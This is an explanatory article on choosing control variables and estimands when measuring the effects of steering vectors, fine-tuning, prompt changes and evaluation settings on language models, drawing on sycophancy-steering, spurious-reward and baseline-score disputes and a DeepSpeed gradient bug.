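# Choosing control variables when measuring the effects of steering, fine-tuning and prompt changes on language models

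## Causal effects, control variables and the parts of a model experiment

A control variable is something a researcher holds constant, matches on or adjusts for while estimating the effect of one thing on another. Statisticians, epidemiologists and economists have spent decades working out which control variables improve an estimate and which make it worse. Researchers who alter a language model and measure what changed face the same choice. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats a new prompt template, a different mix of training data or a new rule for sending queries to models as a causal intervention that can be analysed in the same way as a drug or a job-training scheme.

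The effects being measured are often small. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tracked flattery through the training of three open models. Preference training, which teaches a model from people's choices between pairs of answers, raised flattery in only four of nine comparisons, and in those four the average increase was 4.2 percentage points. A careless comparison can produce a difference of that size even when the training had no effect.

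### A steering experiment on 400 prompts

Suppose a chat model tends to agree with whatever its user has just said, a habit that AI researchers call sycophancy. A researcher wants to reduce it with a steering vector: a direction that she adds to the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it reads and writes text. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, did this to the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Buchan averaged the activations at layer 8 over cases where the model disagreed with the user, subtracted the average over cases where it agreed, and added the resulting vector v while the model generated text:

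A_new = A_old + α·v

The number α is the dose.

The rest of the example uses invented numbers. The researcher writes 400 prompts. The user states a taste in 200 of them (for example, that cats are better than dogs) and makes a factual claim in the other 200. She runs all 400 on the original model and on the steered model, at one dose. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer for flattery from 0 to 100. The average score is 58 without steering and 46 with it.

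Here the steering vector is the intervention, the original and steered models are the two arms, and the judge's score is the outcome. For prompt number i, write Y_i(1) for the score with steering and Y_i(0) for the score without it. Statisticians call these the potential outcomes. The effect on that prompt is Y_i(1) − Y_i(0), and the average effect is

τ = E[Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)],

where E stands for the average over prompts. In the example the estimate of τ is 46 − 58 = −12 points.

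In medicine or economics, nobody sees both potential outcomes for the same person, since a patient cannot both take a drug and go without it. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, calls this "the fundamental problem of causal inference", a name from the statistician Paul Holland. Experiments on language models mostly avoid the problem, because a researcher can run the same weights on the same prompt twice, once in each arm. But a model normally picks its words partly at random, so a single run in each arm doesn't show the spread of answers the model might have given.

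She has to decide exactly what quantity the −12 estimates, which is called the estimand. It could cover only these 400 prompts or everything users might type, one trained model or all the models that the same recipe might have produced, and the judge's score or the opinion of human readers. The choice of prompts alone can change the answer greatly. At one dose, Buchan found that agreement fell by 88.9% on topics where the model had previously endorsed both of two contradictory opinions, but by only 14.3% on correct factual statements. Before steering, the model had agreed with both sorts of statement more than 90% of the time. A variable is called an effect modifier if the size of the effect differs across its values. In the invented experiment, the effect is −20 points on tastes (80 down to 60) and −4 on factual claims (36 down to 32). The average of −12 therefore applies to an even mix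 of the two, and a different mix would have a different but equally correct average.

The intervention must be defined just as precisely. Imbens argues that "the effect of obesity" is unclear until someone specifies how weight is lost, because diet, exercise and surgery may affect mortality quite differently. Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop causal graphs, disagrees and considers the effect well defined without that detail. Imbens's stricter standard is more useful to an engineer, who would define the intervention as adding a particular vector at a particular layer and dose rather than as "making the model less sycophantic", which is the goal.

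### The causal graph

A causal graph is a drawing with one point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. For the steering experiment, the drawing comes to this:

| Part of the experiment | Before or after the intervention | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Before | Answer, judge's score |
| Training seed (fixes the random parts of training) | Before | Answer, by way of the model's weights |
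| Sampling seed (fixes the random choice of words) | Before | Answer |
| Evaluation settings (chat format, temperature, token limit, choice of judge) | Before | Answer, judge's score |
| Intervention (steering on or off) | – | Answer |
| Answer | After | Length, coherence, judge's score |
| Answer length | After | Judge's score |
| Coherence | After | Judge's score |
| Judge's score | After (the outcome) | Nothing |

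The absent arrows matter as much as the ones in the table. No arrow runs from the prompt to the intervention, because the researcher steers the model on every prompt, whatever it contains. Imbens observes that persuading an audience that an arrow is absent is harder than thinking of reasons to include one. An arrow's absence is easier to defend in model experiments, because the researcher wrote the code that decides which arm runs.

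Length is a deterministic function of the answer. Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025) warn in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* that deterministic links need care, because two variables can then be statistically independent even though the graph shows an open path between them.

### Four ways to condition

Conditioning on a variable means comparing cases at set values of it, and researchers do this in four ways. They can hold it fixed, for example by running both arms at a temperature of 0.7. They can pair or group by it, comparing the steered answer to prompt 17 with the unsteered answer to prompt 17. They can adjust for it in a regression, modeling the score as a weighted sum of the arm and the variable and taking the weight on the arm as the effect. Or they can filter by it, keeping only cases with certain values, such as answers that the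 judge rates as coherent.

Filtering is the easiest kind of conditioning to overlook, because it usually happens during data cleaning and never appears in a formula. A reader commenting on Gelman's blog post *Resolving disputes between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference* (2009) described a simulation in which two independent variables both influence whether the outcome goes missing. An analyst who uses only the complete records finds a spurious negative relation between the two variables, because dropping the incomplete records conditions on missingness even if no control is added to the regression. Evaluations of language models routinely filter in this way. For example, on one of their three flattery benchmarks, Yang and colleagues scored the untuned base models on coherent answers only.

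### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A **confounder** is a variable that causally affects both which arm a case falls in and the case's outcome. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a router, a program that sends each user query to one of several models. If the router sends the harder queries to the larger model, that model can look worse in the logs.

The steering experiment shows how bad this can get. Imagine that the researcher never ran it, and instead has the logs of a company that switched steering on mainly where it expected flattery: for 160 of the 200 taste prompts and 40 of the 200 factual ones. The steered answers in the log average (160 × 60 + 40 × 32) / 200 = 54.4 points. The unsteered ones average (40 × 80 + 160 × 36) / 200 = 44.8. Steering now appears to *raise* flattery by 9.6 points, although it lowers it on both kinds of prompt. The cure is to compare within each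 kind and then average over the kinds in their true proportions:

τ = E[ E(Y | steered, W) − E(Y | unsteered, W) ],

where W is the kind of prompt. This gives half of −20 plus half of −4, which is −12 again.

A **mediator** is a variable that the intervention changes and through which it affects the outcome. Suppose steering lowers the flattery score by 12 points and shortens answers by 50 words, and the judge adds one point for every ten words regardless of content. Then 5 of the 12 points are due to the change in length. The total effect is −12, and the direct effect, with length held at a set value, is −7. Both are legitimate estimands, but a researcher who adjusts for length and reports −7 as "the effect of steering" has mistaken the direct effect for the total effect. Estimating the direct effect also requires stronger assumptions. Imbens explains that separating the routes requires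 that nothing unmeasured influences both the mediator and the outcome. That is a strong assumption for answer length, because a prompt about the user's own poetry may lead to an answer that is both longer and more flattering.

A **collider** is a variable with two or more causes. Suppose a bell rings whenever at least one of two fair coins lands heads. The coins are independent, but conditioning on the bell links them. Among tosses where it rang, if the first coin landed tails, the second must have landed heads. In a model experiment, hitting the token limit can be a collider, since it may result from a prompt that calls for a long reply or from steering that makes the model ramble. Among the cut-off answers, the unsteered ones come mostly from prompts that call for long replies, while many of the steered ones come from ordinary prompts. Comparing only cut-off answers therefore makes the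 prompts in the two arms differ, even though they were comparable in the full sample.

Pearl's back-door criterion combines these cases into one test. A path is a chain of arrows, pointing in any direction, that connects two variables. A back-door path starts with an arrow pointing into the intervention. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path blocks the path, unless the variable is a collider on that path. A collider already blocks its path, and conditioning on it or on anything it causes removes that block. A set of control variables is enough to estimate the total effect if it contains no consequence of the intervention and leaves every back-door path blocked. In the company's log, the only back-door path is steering ← kind of prompt → score, and grouping by kind of prompt blocks it.

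### What setting the intervention by hand does, and what it leaves open

When a researcher sets the intervention X herself, the causal graph no longer has any arrows into X. Pearl writes this as do(X = x), to distinguish it from observing that X equals x. Every back-door path begins with an arrow into X, so none remain, and the difference between the arms' averages is free of ordinary confounding. Randomised trials achieve this by assigning each patient to an arm at random. Running every prompt in both arms achieves it more completely, because the prompts match exactly instead of on average.

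*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) includes a causal graph with arrows from three design choices, one of them model size, to the reasoning setting under study, and calls all three potential confounders. But the experiment ran every combination of the settings, so none of the three choices influenced which reasoning setting a case received. This removed the arrows from the graph and served the same purpose as adjusting for the three choices.

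The first of two remaining dangers is a setting that changes along with the intervention. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study by Li and Qi that simulated Chinese subjects in Chinese and American subjects in English. The experimenters, rather than a hidden cause, set identity and language together, so no analysis of their data can separate the effects of the two. They would have needed to run each identity in each language. A steering experiment can have the same problem if the steered model needs special software that exposes the activations while the original model runs on a faster engine with a different default temperature. Part of the −12 would then come from the difference in temperature. Such a setting is also a confounder in the wider sense used for model experiments. Prompt edits are especially prone to this problem because, as *Compared to What?* (2026) points out,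 any rewording introduces nuisance differences.

The other danger is conditioning on something the intervention affects. Buchan found that the share of valid answers stayed above 88% up to a dose of α = 2 but fell below 68% at α = 4. Discarding the invalid answers at α = 4 would remove more than 32% of the steered arm, and there is no reason to expect the same prompts to drop out of the other arm. Careful assignment at the start would not prevent this, because the prompts drop out afterwards.

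Coherence can also be used to choose a dose. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports results at doses that keep at least 90% of the baseline's coherence. This rule excludes doses rather than individual answers, so every prompt can stay in both arms, but it changes the estimand to the effect of mild steering.

### Controls that help, harm or do nothing

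An estimate can be wrong because of bias, which remains however much data the researcher collects, or noise, which shrinks as data accumulate. A valid estimate is free from bias, and an efficient one has little noise. Frauen and colleagues imagine an evaluation that relies entirely on a judge biased towards long responses. Scoring more answers would give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

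Controlling for a variable can change an estimate's bias, its noise, both or neither. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019) use seventeen small graphs to classify control variables in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*. The table below applies the main cases to steering experiments that aim to measure the total effect.

| What the variable is | Bias from controlling for it | Noise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
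| Cause of both arm and outcome | Removes bias | Varies | Kind of prompt, in the company's log |
| Cause of the outcome only | None | Often less | Kind of prompt, in the hand-set experiment |
| Cause of the arm only | None, but amplifies bias from any hidden confounder | Often more | Server region that decides whether steering is on |
| Mediator, or an effect of one | Adds bias | – | Answer length; time taken to write the answer |
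| Cause of a mediator | None | Often less | Length that the prompt asks for |
| Effect of the intervention with no link to the outcome | None | Often more | Extra computation that the vector requires |
| Effect of the intervention that shares a hidden cause with the outcome | Adds bias | – | Coherence, if hard prompts lower it and also change the score |
| Effect of the outcome | Adds bias | – | A reviewer's flag, raised after seeing the score |

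The kind of prompt is a necessary control in the log but an optional one in the experiment, because its role depends on how cases were assigned to arms. For the same reason, no list of "good controls" can be carried over from one study to the next. In the hand-set experiment, controlling for the kind of prompt only helps by accounting for variation in the scores, and pairing by prompt does that more thoroughly.

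Cinelli and colleagues also show that some variables measured after the intervention are harmless controls, contrary to a rule of thumb that many researchers learn. The extra computation that a steering vector requires, for example, results from steering but does not alter the text or share a cause with the score, so adjusting for it adds no bias and at worst some noise. If the data contain only selected cases, adjusting for such a variable can even help by blocking a path that the selection opened. The back-door criterion is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The exception is narrow, however, and the variables people most want to control for (length, coherence, whether the model refused) fall outside it because they are features of the text that the judge reads.

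### The dispute over earlier variables

Variables from before the intervention seem safe to control for, and for a long time many statisticians taught that they were. Donald Rubin, who developed the modern theory of potential outcomes, argued in *For Objective Causal Inference, Design Trumps Analysis* (2008) that studies without randomisation should imitate randomised experiments as closely as possible. Because a randomised experiment balances, on average, every earlier characteristic of its subjects, Rubin and his colleague Paul Rosenbaum concluded that an analyst should adjust for all the earlier characteristics on record.

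In 2008 Ian Shrier wrote to the journal *Statistics in Medicine* to ask whether such adjustment could ever increase bias. Three more letters, one of them Pearl's, argued that it could. Rubin rejected all three: the situation they described was rare, and declining to condition on observed covariates was "nonscientific ad hockery". Pearl (2009), in *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*, then answered him with an example from Rubin's own work on tobacco litigation. Seat-belt use causes neither smoking nor lung disease. It does reflect a person's attitude to social norms, which may affect smoking, and their attitude to health and safety, which may affect lung disease. The path runs

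smoking ← attitude to norms → seat-belt use ← attitude to safety → lung disease,

and its shape gives the resulting error the name M-bias. Seat-belt use is a collider. Left alone it blocks the path, and adjusting for it opens the path. Pearl also turned Rubin's phrase around, applying it to conditioning without a causal reason.

Andrew Gelman, a former student of Rubin's, took the practical side and preferred to control for every earlier predictor available, on the ground that in social science nothing has an effect of exactly zero. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, put numbers on the quarrel. In a linear model where the four arrows of the M have strengths a, b, c and d, and the true effect is zero, adjusting for the collider produces a bias of

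−abcd / (1 − (ab)²).

With all four strengths at 0.2, the bias is −0.0016, and at 0.3 it is −0.0082, on a scale where every variable has a standard deviation of 1. The bias is small because it comes from multiplying four modest numbers together. If the middle variable is also a confounder, with all strengths at 0.2, leaving it out gives a bias of 0.056 and including it gives 0.0017. Ding and Miratrix conclude that adjusting is usually the better choice.

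Their formula assumes linear relations, and the bias can be large without them. Gorbach and colleagues give an example with binary variables in which adjusting for the collider shrinks an average effect from 0.16 to 0.06. Pearl was right that the bias exists, and his critics argue plausibly that it seldom matters much in ordinary data. *Principles of confounder selection* (VanderWeele, 2019) offers a workable rule for researchers who cannot draw the whole causal graph. Under this rule, they adjust for earlier variables that cause the exposure, the outcome or both, leave out those known to affect the outcome only through the exposure, and include proxies for any unmeasured common cause of the exposure and outcome. Seat-belt use causes neither smoking nor lung disease, so they would leave it out unless it is a proxy for an unmeasured common cause of the two.

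The camps barely differ on whether to control for consequences of the intervention. Gelman also recommends leaving intermediate outcomes out of the regression, though he adds that an analyst can include them and then work back to the effect of interest.

The dispute over M-bias does not matter in the 400-prompt experiment. M-bias requires a hidden cause of the arm, and the researcher's code alone decides the arm, so adjusting for any feature of the prompts can change only the noise in the estimate. M-bias is possible in router logs, usage data and comparisons between models from different companies, because somebody chose the arm for reasons that the data may not record.

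## When the original model is tested under different settings

Researchers who set the intervention themselves remove ordinary confounding only if the two arms differ in nothing else. Testing a language model involves many choices besides the model, including the prompt template (the fixed wording and chat markers around each question), the temperature (how randomly the model picks its words), the limit on answer length, the hardware, and the answer parser (the program that finds the final answer in the model's text).

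Suppose a researcher tests the original model under settings s₀ and the trained model under settings s₁. Write Y(0, s) for the original model's average score under settings s, and Y(1, s) for the trained model's. Then

Y(1, s₁) − Y(0, s₀) = [Y(1, s₁) − Y(0, s₁)] + [Y(0, s₁) − Y(0, s₀)].

The first bracket is the effect of training, measured under s₁. The second is the effect of changing the original model's settings. That effect is entirely bias, and rerunning that model under s₁ removes it.

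### How far settings move a score

By early 2025 many groups had published small models trained to reason about mathematics, and they tested them under very different settings. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) list temperatures from 0 to 0.7, answer limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), and from 1 to 64 attempts per question. To find out how much these settings matter, they varied one at a time on nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Their main tests were MATH-500, which has 500 questions, AMC'23, which has 40, and AIME'24, which has 30 questions from an American mathematics competition, each worth 3.3 percentage points.

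| What they varied | Range | Largest change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling seed | 20 seeds | 15 points on AIME'24, 13 on AMC'23 |
| Temperature | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1 | 15 points |
| Top-p (how much of the unlikely vocabulary the model may use) | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1 | 8 points |
| Hardware | Five computing clusters | 8 points on AIME'24 |
| Evaluation software | Two packages | 4.5 points on AIME'24 |

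Changing the seed produces only noise, and the team recommends averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. But the effects of temperature and top-p remained after the team averaged over seeds, and so did the differences between clusters, even though a cluster isn't part of the model. The evidence that software matters is weaker. One model scored 26.6% with both packages, while the second scored 22.2% with one package and 17.7% with the other. Those scores are averages of three runs on 30 questions, so the gap is about four answers out of 90.

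The team then retested published models under a common set-up: the same software and graphics processor type, ten seeds on AIME and AMC, a limit on answer length suited to each model family, and the best temperature and top-p for each model. Many claimed gains shrank or disappeared. The table gives accuracy in percent for the original model, then the trained one. AIME'25 is the following year's competition.

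| Trained model | Original model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | Did the gain survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1, 2 and 3 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 28.9 to 31.3 | 22.3 → 21.3 to 24.7 | No |
| STILL-3 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 34.7 | 22.3 → 24.0 | No |
| II-Thought | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 32.0 | 22.3 → 24.0 | Modestly, mainly on AIME'24 |
| FastCuRL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 36.3 | 22.3 → 27.0 | Modestly, mainly on AIME'24 |
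| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | Yes |
| Light-R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 52.3 → 53.0 | 39.0 → 41.0 | No |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | On AIME'24 only |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | Yes |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. Two other models, both called L1, also scored no higher than their original model, but their developers had trained them mainly to write shorter answers. All the models in the table were trained with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. Models trained to imitate worked solutions from stronger models did better. OpenThinker, for example, scored 30.5% on AIME'24, up from 12.3% for its starting model, and 26.0% on AIME'25, up from 7.3%.

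"No" in the last column means the team found no statistically significant gain. With 30 questions and standard deviations of about five points between runs, they could easily miss a real improvement of two or three points. The retest does rule out the large gains claimed for Open-RS.

### The dispute over random rewards

The best-known dispute about a starting score concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and the training algorithm makes the correct ones more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the check with a coin toss when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 28.8 points in the first version of the work and by 29.1 in the later preprint. Rewarding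 only wrong answers also raised accuracy. On models from the Llama and OLMo families, random rewards had little effect or lowered accuracy.

Training with random rewards raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained Python code from 65% to more than 90%. The model couldn't run the code, but before training its answers with code were right more often than the others. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so random rewards alone would push any given answer down as often as up. Shao and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, a rule that stops reinforcing a change once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its previous value. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its ceiling at 0.024, but a token with a probability of 0.85 can't reach its ceiling, which would be 1.02. Over many updates, this favours whatever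 the model already tends to write.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined this work and six other papers and objected to the starting scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the same untrained model at 64.3% on MATH-500, and two other research groups also found about 64%. Using 64.3% instead of 49.4% as the starting score reduces every gain by 14.9 points. The table uses the gains that the critics quote, which come from the first version of the paper.

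| Reward used in training | Final accuracy | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.2 | 28.8 | 13.9 |
| The model's own most common answer | 75.9 | 26.5 | 11.6 |
| Wrong answers only | 74.0 | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Answer given in the required format | 65.8 | 16.4 | 1.5 |

With the higher starting score, training with random rewards produces 47% of the gain from training with correct ones, compared with 74% with the lower starting score. The gap between the two rewards is 7.4 points either way, because the original model's score cancels out when two trained models are compared. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with spurious rewards as a diagnostic control. Comparing against this control keeps errors in the starting score from affecting a claim about the reward.

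The last column subtracts a score measured in one laboratory's set-up from a score measured in another's, which is the same flaw the critics were complaining about. One reader replied that a better set-up might add 15 points to every model's score, including the trained models', or might help only the untrained model, and that the critique gave no way to tell which. Finding out would require rerunning both the trained and untrained models under the better set-up. The critics agreed, but as far as they knew the papers had not released the trained weights. Chandak and colleagues asked future authors to publish weights and individual answers. The reader concluded that the seven papers gave too little evidence for their claims, but did not say that the claims were false.

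The random-reward model's score under the better set-up is missing. If that set-up adds nothing to the trained model's score, the gain from random rewards is 6.5 points. If it adds the full 14.9 points, the gain is still 21.4, but the trained model would have to score 85.7%, which is hard to believe. In the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, and even Alibaba's instruction-tuned version reached only 82.9%. The same three models gained between 12.2 and 15.1 points over the original when all were tested under the same set-up. Their training recipes differed from the disputed one, but that range includes the 13.9-point gain that remains for correct rewards in the critics' calculation.

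### Later reruns

Better evidence comes from Shao and colleagues themselves, who ran the untrained model under five prompts, with these results on MATH-500:

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Answers the parser could read (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's default | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| Prompt from the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| Prompt used by Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6 | 93.1 |
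| Meaningless Latin filler text | 68.8 | 84.1 |

The filler text alone raised accuracy by 19.4 points, almost as much as training with random rewards did. The prompt that Hochlehnert and colleagues used accounts for 12.2 of the disputed 14.9 points. Readability explains only part of the pattern, since the "Math Problem:" prompt produced fewer readable answers than the default and still scored higher. Another prompt made the model begin with a sentence announcing that it would use Python, which raised accuracy to 64.4%, so a single sentence could produce much of the effect of the training.

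The team also trained the model under each of the five prompts and tested it under the same one, so the original and trained models shared a prompt. The runs with the first three prompts in the table ended at similar accuracy but started up to 13.8 points apart, so their gains must have differed by about as much. If the random-reward runs followed this pattern, their gain under the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt was roughly 8 points, close to the critics' 6.5. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team's post about the full preprint, describes the results as robust across prompts. Some gain did appear under more than one prompt, but its size depended on the prompt.

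Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the training and looked at the chat template, the markers that present a question as a user's message. Alibaba had trained the base model on plain text, without this template. The untrained model scored about 72% without the template and about 22 points lower with it. Random-reward training brought the model back to roughly the level it had reached without the template. Wu and colleagues conclude that the apparent gains largely reflect adaptation to the format. Their comparison uses a different prompt for each arm, so it does not measure the effect of training under either prompt. It does answer the critics' practical question of whether the same accuracy was available without training.

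None of this fully explains why random rewards change a model. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to earlier exposure to the test questions, and they found no reliable gain from random rewards on freshly generated arithmetic. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the clipping effect is too small to teach the model anything, and report gains in Llama models too. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four training algorithms and found that GRPO with random rewards improved the model under one training seed and harmed it under another, while two algorithms without clipping left it unchanged.

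Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on generated arithmetic with an OLMo model. In one set of 16 runs that started at 13.5%, the average gain was 13.7 points and the best run ended at 57%. Because the problems were generated, exposure to test questions can't fully explain the gains, but a single lucky run can be mistaken for a discovery. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, treats the question as open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

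### When identical settings still favour one arm

Using the same settings in both arms removes the second bracket in the equation above. The score may still not measure what the researcher cares about, because the same parser or length limit can affect two models differently.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) shows how the parser that extracts a model's answer can inflate the measured gain from training. Many parsers for mathematics look for the final answer inside a "boxed" command. Reinforcement learning on mathematics teaches a model to use that command, and the model then uses it on other subjects too. Lyu collected answers to multiple-choice questions outside mathematics from four published pairs of original and trained models, and scored every answer twice. The average gain was 22.5 points with parsers copied from public code and 4.0 points with a parser that accepted a clearly stated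 answer anywhere in the text. Pooled over 46 comparisons, 82% of the gain came from a change in where the model wrote its answer.

Lyu wrote the second parser, so the parser itself might have produced the result. When two language models read a sample of the answers, with a third to settle disagreements, the share was 77%. Asking for the box in the prompt reduced the share only from 82% to 79%. On mathematics questions with free-form answers, both models already boxed nearly all their answers, and the parsers that read only the box showed almost no such gain. A larger pair with 32 billion parameters, trained by a different recipe, also showed almost none. The 82% therefore applies to these models and parsers, not to every published gain. Lyu also did not rerun the developers' published evaluations.

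Length limits work in a similar way. A model that runs out of tokens before answering scores zero, so

score = (share of answers finished) × (share of finished answers that are right).

In a made-up example, the original model finishes 50% of its answers and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 40%. The trained model finishes 80% and gets 85% of those right, for a score of 68%. Of the 28-point gain, 30 × 0.85 = 25.5 points come from finishing more answers, and 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 points come from getting more of the finished answers right.

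Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, applied a fuller version of this split to 20 trained models and their originals, all of which reason at length before answering. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, how often models finished accounted for 82% of the change in score (the match with Lyu's figure is a coincidence). Yang then selected problems on which the trained models had finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens, and tested both sets of models on them again. On these new answers, the originals scored 44% and the trained models 68%, but the originals scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens.

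A low token limit can also disadvantage the trained model. Open-Reasoner-Zero's original model finished 98% of its answers within 2,000 tokens, but the trained version wrote longer answers and finished only 65%. Yang recommends comparing the two models with a token limit at least as high as the one used in training.

In both cases the setting is the same in each arm, so it isn't a confounder. The place where the model writes its answer and the length of its reasoning are mediators. The 22.5 points are a correct total effect on the score those parsers produce, but a poor estimate of the effect on how often the model knows the answer, which is what readers take "accuracy" to mean. Lyu changed how the outcome is measured, which required only the stored answers. Solving the length-limit problem requires rerunning both models with a higher limit.

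### Identical settings or the best settings for each model

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across tests. This seems to contradict the rule that the arms should differ in nothing but the intervention. The two designs estimate different quantities:

effect under shared settings s = Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)

effect under best settings = max over s of Y(1, s) − max over s of Y(0, s).

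The first is the right estimand for someone who has already fixed the settings. A company that runs its assistant with one prompt and a limit of 4,000 tokens wants to know what training does under those conditions, and a model that finishes within that limit is more useful to it. The second suits a claim about ability, because if a better prompt gives the original model the same accuracy, the training has not enabled anything that was out of reach before. Chandak and colleagues were asking about ability, while the 21.4 points measure the effect of training for a user of Alibaba's default prompt. Part of the dispute was therefore about which quantity a paper on "reasoning" should report.

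The two estimates agree when a change of settings moves both models' scores by the same amount. They disagree when the setting changes the size of the training effect, as the prompt did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Under the default prompt, training with random rewards adds 21.4 points. When each model gets its best prompt, the original model reaches 68.8% with filler text, or about 72% without the template in tests by Wu and colleagues. The trained model reaches at least 70.8%, and it is unknown how much a better prompt would raise its score, so its advantage could be close to zero.

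Shared settings can unintentionally favour one arm, particularly when the researcher chose them while developing the trained model. Tuning the settings for each arm introduces a different problem, because the best score from eleven temperatures tested on 30 questions is partly luck, and an arm with more tries has more chances to get a lucky score. The remedy is to tune on separate questions and give both arms the same number of tries. The search should include only settings that a user could sensibly choose for a particular model, such as the prompt, temperature and token limit. Hardware, evaluation software and the parser's rules should stay the same for both arms, since a gain from switching clusters is not useful evidence about a model.

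For the steering experiment in the previous section, shared settings are the natural choice, because the operator would add the vector to an assistant without changing its prompt. If the researcher claims that steering reduces flattery more than any instruction could, she would have to compare best settings, which means also looking for the best instruction for the unsteered model. When runs take little compute, she can test the model with and without steering under each of several prompts and publish all the results. Five prompts would take ten runs, and readers could then calculate the effect under either shared or best settings.

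## When training code, tuning effort or earlier exposure differs

Testing two models with identical settings does not correct for differences in how developers produced them. Many papers compare two training methods, each with its own training code, learning rate and sometimes base model. All of these affect the score, and rerunning the tests will only reproduce the misleading difference.

### Faulty code in one arm

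The standard way to teach a language model to reason is supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. Several groups have reported that mixed methods, which combine the two kinds of training in a single stage, beat this standard pipeline. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) traced much of the reported advantage to two faults in the code used to train the supervised baselines.

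The more damaging fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. A full batch of examples rarely fits in a graphics processor's memory, so the code splits it into micro-batches. For each one it computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change every weight. It adds the gradients together and passes the sum to the optimizer, the routine that updates the weights. To save memory, DeepSpeed can run the optimizer on the computer's main processor, and the code must then copy the gradients across. A change in September 2024 put the copying step in a branch that ran only for the first micro-batch. With K micro-batches, the optimizer should have received

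g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K,

but it received only g₁. If the code splits a batch of 64 solutions into eight micro-batches, 56 of the 64 have no influence on the update. No error message appears. The gradients are unusually small, but a researcher would need a second implementation to know that.

The other fault was in how OpenRLHF, a package built on DeepSpeed, averaged the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each token of a solution. It averaged the loss within each small group of solutions and then averaged those averages. Suppose one group has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct average is (200 + 900) / 1,000 = 1.1, but the faulty code gives 1.5 because each token in the shorter group counts nine times as much as each token in the longer one. The method came from pretraining code, where it gives the correct average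 because every group is packed to the same length.

LUFFY, one of the mixed methods, was built in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, while its supervised baseline was trained with OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed. The optimizer fault therefore lowered the baseline's results but did not affect LUFFY's. The averaging fault was less one-sided, since early versions of verl had it too. Because the package changed along with the method, the baseline had to be retrained to separate their effects.

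Limozin and colleagues repaired the faults separately and then together in experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scores are averages over six tests, five of them in mathematics.

| Supervised baseline | Average score | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimizer repaired | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 | 0.2 |
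| Separate implementation in verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

Two independently written packages now give matching results in the last row, which is the best evidence that the repair was complete. Repairing the optimizer alone recovers 5.1 of the 5.7 points. The averaging fault contributes 0.6 or 0.8 points, depending on which repair comes first, and with three runs per row, a difference that small could be noise.

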